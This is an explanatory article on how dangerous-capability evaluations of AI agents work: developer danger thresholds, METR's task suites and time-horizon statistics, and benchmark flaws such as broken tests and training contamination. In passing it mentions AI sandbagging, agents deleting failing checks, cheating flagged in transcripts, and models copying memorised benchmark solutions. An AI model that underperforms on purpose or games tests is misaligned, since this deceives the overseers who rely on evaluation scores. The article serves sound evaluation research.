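# Can evaluations keep pace with autonomous, long-horizon AI systems?

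## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation meant to decide?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or carrying out AI research with little human help. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests during development and before release, as do government institutes and independent organisations. Many of the tasks look just like those in an ordinary benchmark, but more depends on the results, which inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, with what safeguards and, in the extreme case, whether to continue developing it.

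### The parts of a test

Suppose testers want to know whether an AI system can fix a bug. They take a calendar-date library in which one function returns the wrong day in leap years, give the system the bug report, and ask it to fix the function.

The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, passes it the bug report, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, and repeats the loop. A model that uses tools in this way and takes many steps towards a goal on its own is an agent. Here the agent might search for the faulty function, reproduce the error, edit a line, find that the edit broke something else, and try again.

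The test runs in an evaluation environment, made up of machines, networks, accounts and data. Testers try to isolate this environment, partly so that the agent cannot look up a published fix or affect anyone outside the test. The attempt ends when the agent stops or exhausts its token budget, the limit on how much text the model may read and write. A scorer then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For a bug fix, the scorer can be a program that runs checks hidden from the agent; for less clear-cut tasks, it may be another model or a person. Testers learn very little from one bug, so they collect many tasks into a task suite, run the agent several times on each, and report how often it succeeds. They may also pay skilled programmers to attempt the same tasks to get a human baseline.

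Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail the leap-year task with a bare prompt but solve it once testers add a better search tool or a larger budget, so a score reflects both the model and its set-up. This matters a great deal when testers are worried about what a determined attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company handles severe risks, therefore calls for testing at the highest-capability settings, with the best available scaffolds, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons.

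### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests whether the agent can repair the date function. A propensity evaluation tests whether it tends to delete the failing check instead. A safeguard evaluation tests whether a monitor would catch the deletion and block it. One result may not predict the others, because a model may have an ability that it hardly ever uses, and a monitor that is good enough for one model may be useless against a more capable one.

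A full assessment of risk needs evidence on capability, propensity and safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers all three in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The section on misaligned models (models that act on aims their developers did not intend) makes a series of numbered claims. One, about capability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others concern propensity, including the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The rest concern safeguards that would probably prevent a catastrophe if misalignment did exist. OpenAI also tests models and safeguards separately at each stage from training to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

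The subject here is capability, and propensity and safeguards matter only where they affect what a capability score means. For example, if a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in a test, its low score reflects a propensity, and testers will be wrong to read it as a lack of ability.

### Where developers draw the line

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards or other action become necessary. OpenAI sets two such levels in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means that a model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no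 ready precedent. These definitions date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising them, but the company was still applying the Critical threshold in September, when its *Path to Astra* named the first model to meet that threshold in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company rewrote it in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (at two levels), misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It has no threshold for cyber abilities. Google DeepMind's comparable document, the Frontier Safety Framework, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

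The thresholds for cyber abilities and AI research are these:

| Threshold | Condition | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
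| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls |
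| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | The model amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running | The same halt as for cyber |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | Logging and analysis of all critical AI development work, alignment assessments, externally reviewed Risk Reports |

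Each condition in the table describes an effect in the world, either what attackers could accomplish or how fast research moves, rather than a test score. A task suite can provide evidence about these effects but can't measure them directly.

Anthropic's research threshold is the furthest from anything a tester could run in a laboratory. It concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, which means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings 3 times more computing power and a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or 3 × 3 = 9 times the "effective" scale. Because progress compounds, a doubled pace would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the input need not give twice the progress. In July 2026 the company clarified, after some confusion, that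 the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace level. In the same revision, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold can also apply on the basis of a forecast, since the wording covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported from a company filing that Anthropic made such a determination in November on the basis of future models.

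A threshold could instead be defined by a score. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek trade press, OpenAI recently proposed shared industry limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Such a score is far easier to monitor than a balance of power between attackers and defenders. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values with one another, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show which attacks have become possible, so the link between a score and harm would still have to be established separately.

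### From a score to a decision

An agent might solve 30 of 40 exercises that require it to find and exploit a flaw in a small program. Using that result to decide whether to release the agent requires several inferences.

The first goes from the result to an estimate of capability. Testers have to believe that the model achieved its 30 successes by the intended route, that the 10 failures reflect the model's limits and not a clumsy scaffold or a small budget, and that the exercises resemble real software closely enough. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring proxies. It sets "indicative thresholds" for them, which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the real threshold. If the company wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as an expert attempt to draw out dangerous behaviour or a study by an outside evaluator.

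The next step is to infer possible harm from capability, which requires a threat model: an account of who would use the ability, against what target, with what access, and what stands in their way. A model that can exploit small programs could enable more harm if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted security firms can use it under monitoring. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much sensitive material it can reach, and testing the model alone could not reveal either. Judgments about capability and harm can differ in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already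 crossed an early-warning threshold.

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for further study. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment", so a score above or below the indicative line does not determine the group's conclusion. If a threshold applies, the group examines a second report on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Company leadership can reject the group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination.

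Factors unrelated to the tested model can also affect the decision. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided it says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic's position has changed more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required mitigations in place before models reached the next capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The same evidence about a model could therefore have led to a different decision in 2023 than in 2026. GovAI also notes that frameworks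 of this type have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so these changes matter beyond company policy.

The evaluation gap is the difference between what a test shows about a model and what people need to know to make a decision about it. The gap can open when a scorer accepts a fake repair, because the result then doesn't show what the model can do. Better tasks would fix that problem, but they wouldn't help if the threat model considers only lone criminals when a well-funded group is the likelier user, because even good scores would then be a poor guide to harm. Nor would they help if a sound assessment arrives after the release date, too late to inform the decision.

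### Showing an ability and ruling it out

One clean success is enough to show that an agent can fix the leap-year bug, no matter how many other attempts fail. To show that it cannot, testers have to argue that it would also fail under all the conditions they did not try, such as other prompts, other tools, a budget ten times larger, further training on similar bugs, or several agents working together.

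Let E be the set of all the ways someone could set up and use the model. The model can do the task if it succeeds under at least one set-up in E, and cannot if it fails under every one. Testers can try only a small part of E, and E keeps growing after the test as people invent better scaffolds. This is why OpenAI treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

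Even when an agent succeeds at a test, it is easier to show that it has an ability than that it has crossed a threshold. An agent that exploits one unknown flaw in one hardened system has shown only that it can exploit that flaw. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to many systems, so someone still has to generalise from the cases tested. No single run could demonstrate a doubling in the pace of AI research.

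A rule-out is a finding that a model is not capable enough to cross a danger threshold. The evidence is usually that the model fails at something much easier than the dangerous task. For example, if an agent cannot repair one faulty function after a serious effort to elicit its best performance, it probably could not rewrite the whole library. This reasoning worked well while models were weak. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks.

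In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to explicitly require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explained that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or raise alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped its earlier sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to say how wide a buffer should be. That admission is important because the affirmative case depends on an accurate estimate of how far the model is from the threshold.

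The argument weakens as models start to pass the easy tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that a new model had not crossed its AI-research threshold of the time, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model. When a developer cannot rule out an ability, it has to decide how to act without knowing whether the model has it. Anthropic responded in February by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model, though its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework provides for work on safeguards to begin once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

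## How is a test for a coding or research agent built?

Evidence that a model has or lacks an ability comes from tasks that someone has to write, set up and score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the length of tasks leading agents can complete, explains how METR runs its tests.

### Writing the tasks

Testers first choose tasks that represent the ability they are worried about. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gave three reasons: the catastrophes that most worry METR depend on abilities in these fields, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can often check whether the work is right, which is much harder to do for the quality of a short story.

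Some of the tasks take a person seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another, writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table, might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest, which takes a person roughly eight hours, is to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent its inputs) are scrambled. Another long task is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Rein said the MD5 task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions, so tasks that take people equally long can test quite different things.

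Each task also needs an environment with the right files, software versions and permissions. For a repair to open-source code, testers restore the project to its state just before the real fix and install everything it depends on. Small mismatches in the environment can make good code fail. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, the research organisation uses only 484 of the 500 problems in a popular coding benchmark because it has validated only those on its own machines.

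The instructions have to cover everything the scorer will check, without giving away the solution. Someone who knows the answer can easily leave out a detail that nobody else would guess. METR tries to make each task self-contained and generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools.

To find out how hard a task is, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. They are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might be much faster. In the opinion piece *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that the original suite had only about three successful timings per task, mostly from people in METR's professional network who were paid by the hour. METR also paid bonuses for speed, which should have discouraged them from working slowly,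 but three timings is still a small sample. The longest tasks have even fewer human timings. When METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

### Running the agent

METR first tries the model on a small development set. Staff choose a scaffold, which may be one of their own or a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then score the model on a separate, larger test set, because a scaffold tuned on the scoring tasks could work well only on those tasks.

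The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. A single attempt could mislead because agents are inconsistent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR does about 1,000 runs to test a model. In theory the runs take a day, but staff often have to restart them because a machine breaks down or a task needs fixing. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens. Language models, keyword searches and people flag transcripts in which the agent may have cheated. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide their scores. The whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks per model.

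### Three kinds of test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests agents on software problems that programmers have already solved. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report or feature request (an "issue") and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. To solve the problem, the fix must pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, to show that the agent has not broken something else. Many of the original problems were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with engineers to review 1,699 problems from the set and kept 500, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

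This design is easy to reuse, since nobody has to read the agent's code, but it gives no credit for partial success. RE-Bench, which METR released in late 2024, scores agents on a continuous scale. It has seven problems in machine-learning research engineering. In one of them, the scrambled network, an agent scores higher the more of the network's performance it restores. Human experts work on the same problems under time limits, so testers can compare people and agents after equal amounts of time and see who makes better use of extra hours. Rein said that engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well. RE-Bench problems now form part of METR's larger suite. They are closer to research than a bug fix is, but the agent doesn't choose the question or the number to improve.

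Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a number. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the open web.

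The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both left more than half of their credit unspent. When an AI reviewer kept rejecting their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments.

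The team repeated one project with a different model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and saw most of the same failures, so a poor scaffold probably doesn't explain the result. The result still calls for caution because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. No human researcher tackled the same questions in six days, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a person on equal terms.

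The usual alternative, sending AI-written papers to a conference for anonymous review, has worse problems. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit dozens of papers and publicise only the one that was accepted.

### How hidden tests go wrong

Programmers normally write tests to check one particular change, and those tests may reject other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, even though experts had already checked the benchmark.

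In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails with an error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the instructions did not specify. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three.

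The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible, even a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so the apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been partly due to the benchmark's ceiling.

Models can exceed such a ceiling if they were trained on the answers. Training contamination, the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data, is likely here because developers train on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of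 the software had added this parameter, and the model added it to its solution.

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue. Google's model could do so given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but knowing that a model has memorised some answers isn't enough to work out how many points to subtract from its score. Unfair tests make this worse, because a model that remembers an arbitrary function name passes where a better programmer who hasn't seen the name would fail.

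METR's suite also includes tasks with public solutions. Witkin checked 35 of the task families in its original version and found that 11 consisted of such tasks.

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July. By then the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found that 200 of them were broken. Software engineers put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

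Many of the faults make scores too low, as in SWE-bench Verified, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are incomplete or misleading. But some tests check too little of the requested feature, so an unfinished fix passes and the score is too high. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found.

These errors don't neatly cancel out. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It might pass them because the tests are lax, or because it guesses an unstated requirement or has found the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some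 models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. A gap of a few points between two models on such a benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of which is the better programmer.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even flawless tests cover only part of what makes code useful. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the hidden tests. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have used without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but the agent hadn't written adequate tests for any of those four, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original work took.

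That was a small study with one model, and METR's own staff did the judging. METR (2026) published a larger one in March. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models on SWE-bench Verified problems, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which were which. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR scaled the agents' results against that figure rather than 100%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the change didn't fix the issue or broke something else.

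The agents had only one try, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was from September 2025. Still, the result shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench doesn't mean an agent can take over 60% of a project's issues.

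METR also had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found a good one for only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which measured something different. OpenAI looked at problems that o3 often failed and checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether tests in three of the 12 projects had actually rejected one. A test that could reject a correct fix may still have rejected only bad code in METR's sample.

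Automatic scoring also affects which tasks end up in a suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it favours clearly defined tasks over messier ones that resemble real work. METR has acknowledged much of this. Its original tasks rarely involved other agents, scarce resources, a changing environment or the risk that a single mistake would cause failure, and no model then available succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of them. Developers also often train models on automatically scored tasks, so models are likely to be strongest on the tasks that are easiest to test.

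In November 2026 METR published results from a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

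Tests like these resemble real research more closely, but experts must spend hours or days on each result, so there are few results. Suppose an agent could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, the median forecast of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand. Given two projects, it would still fail both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Two rejections therefore cannot distinguish an agent that never succeeds from one that succeeds fairly often, although the transcripts help by showing why the agents failed. An automatic suite with 1,000 runs can detect much smaller differences, but its tasks matter less.

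Which kind of test is better depends on the danger. An attacker needs a working exploit, not tidy code, so a pass-or-fail test suits many hacking tasks. The thresholds for automated AI research are harder to match with a test, because research includes both the engineering that agents already do well and the choice of what to try next. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it comes from improving those results, automatic tests may be closer to the real risk than their artificial tasks suggest.

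## How is the length of task an agent can complete measured?

METR summarises an agent's results on its task suite as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to complete it, at which the agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because ordinary benchmarks are hard to compare with one another. Models soon do very well on a benchmark, researchers build a harder one, and nobody can say how 60% on the new test relates to 95% on the old one. Giving every task a human completion time puts three-second questions and day-long projects on the same scale, so models tested on either can be compared.

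In METR's data, the time people need to complete a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests a reason. Agents seem to struggle more with stringing together many actions than with any single step, and longer tasks involve more steps. But METR observed this relationship on one set of tasks, and it may not hold for others.

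### Fitting the curve

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single-step questions that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 came from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven were the eight-hour research problems of RE-Bench. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, rather than the ordinary average of 2.5, so one very slow person has less influence. Only 286 of 558 human attempts on HCAST tasks succeeded, and leaving out the failed ones may make hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional.

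METR then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time. Let t be the human time for a task, H the 50% time horizon, and b a positive number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why H is called the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor, exp(−b), whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16.

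The 80% horizon, t₈₀, follows from the same formula. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b(log₂ H − log₂ t₈₀) = ln 4. Dividing by b gives log₂(H/t₈₀) = ln 4 / b, so the 80% horizon is about 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon, H.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported both values for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. So b = 1.39/3.42, or about 0.4, and each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. These two values determine the whole curve:

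| Human time for the task | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope (b) of about 0.6. Opus 4.5 has a shallower curve, with a 50% horizon almost 11 times its 80% horizon. The Decoder noted that the model's 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The 50% horizon can therefore rise sharply without the model becoming more reliable on half-hour tasks.

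The difference in slope could also be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They start from a version of the formula that METR had also tried, in which all models share one slope, b. This version predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes do. With a shared b, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must improve by the same proportion. Whether Opus 4.5 made progress at 80% therefore depends partly on which curve METR fits.

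The logistic shape also has no theory behind it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, treats the curve as a convenient form and the horizons as summaries of one benchmark. It compares the curve with a rival assumption, that success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if an agent had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of work. Both give similar rankings and roughly similar 50% horizons, but they would differ much more at higher success rates. Under exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be 93 minutes instead of the logistic curve's 27. The 50% figure is safer to rely on than values far out on the curve, which depend more on the assumed shape.

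### What a five-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with a five-hour horizon might therefore finish a five-hour task in an hour. An agent that runs for a week might also have a horizon of only ten minutes.

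Each task must also be a coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and work at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

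An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's full day of work. One reason is that METR times people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 minutes to an hour and a half. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

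Even within the suite, a 50% horizon does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent gets the same result on all its attempts at a task 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every attempt were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve. Something other than a task's length, such as an unfamiliar tool, must often decide the outcome. Running the agent more times on the same tasks therefore adds little information, so METR needs more tasks, and long ones are the hardest to make.

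### How the models outgrew the tasks

To estimate H with any confidence, METR needs tasks the agent usually solves and tasks it usually fails. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the lower limit on its horizon is still reliable, but the upper limit is very uncertain. This had begun to happen by late 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR put the upper limit for Opus 4.5 at over 20 hours, more than four times the central estimate, and said this was probably noise.

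METR calculates these limits by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the real results, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies. If the horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, it will vary widely with how often those tasks are drawn.

The larger suite of January 2026, with 228 tasks, was meant to fix this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it reduced the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though METR still called the intervals very wide. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks were in the suite. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

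By then the new suite was already running out of hard tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein had warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

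The formula shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose b is 0.4, as for Opus 4.5. A model with a 5-hour horizon would solve 34% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 66-hour horizon would solve 69%. If the suite had five such tasks, the first model would solve about 1.7 on average and the second about 3.5. One or two lucky results could move a model most of the way from one end of the interval to the other. The interval covers 3.7 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the pace Kwa and colleagues had measured, one doubling every seven months.

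Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. We can reasonably conclude that Mythos Preview was stronger than most earlier models, but not that it was four hours better than Opus 4.6, which was measured at 12 hours.

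Forecasters had not expected models to outgrow the task suite so soon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. The forecaster's median prediction for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. The forecaster did not take that figure literally, but revised the forecast because of it.

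### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks, which they used to test publicly available models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. They write in their title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The length of task that AI agents can complete has continued to grow exponentially. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubled every seven months.

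In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours, by their count) between late 2028 and early 2031. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, reaching 167 would take only about two more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in the first half of 2027, and even at the old pace they would get there before the end of that year. These dates depend on the 40-hour estimate, which is less certain than the early points on the chart.

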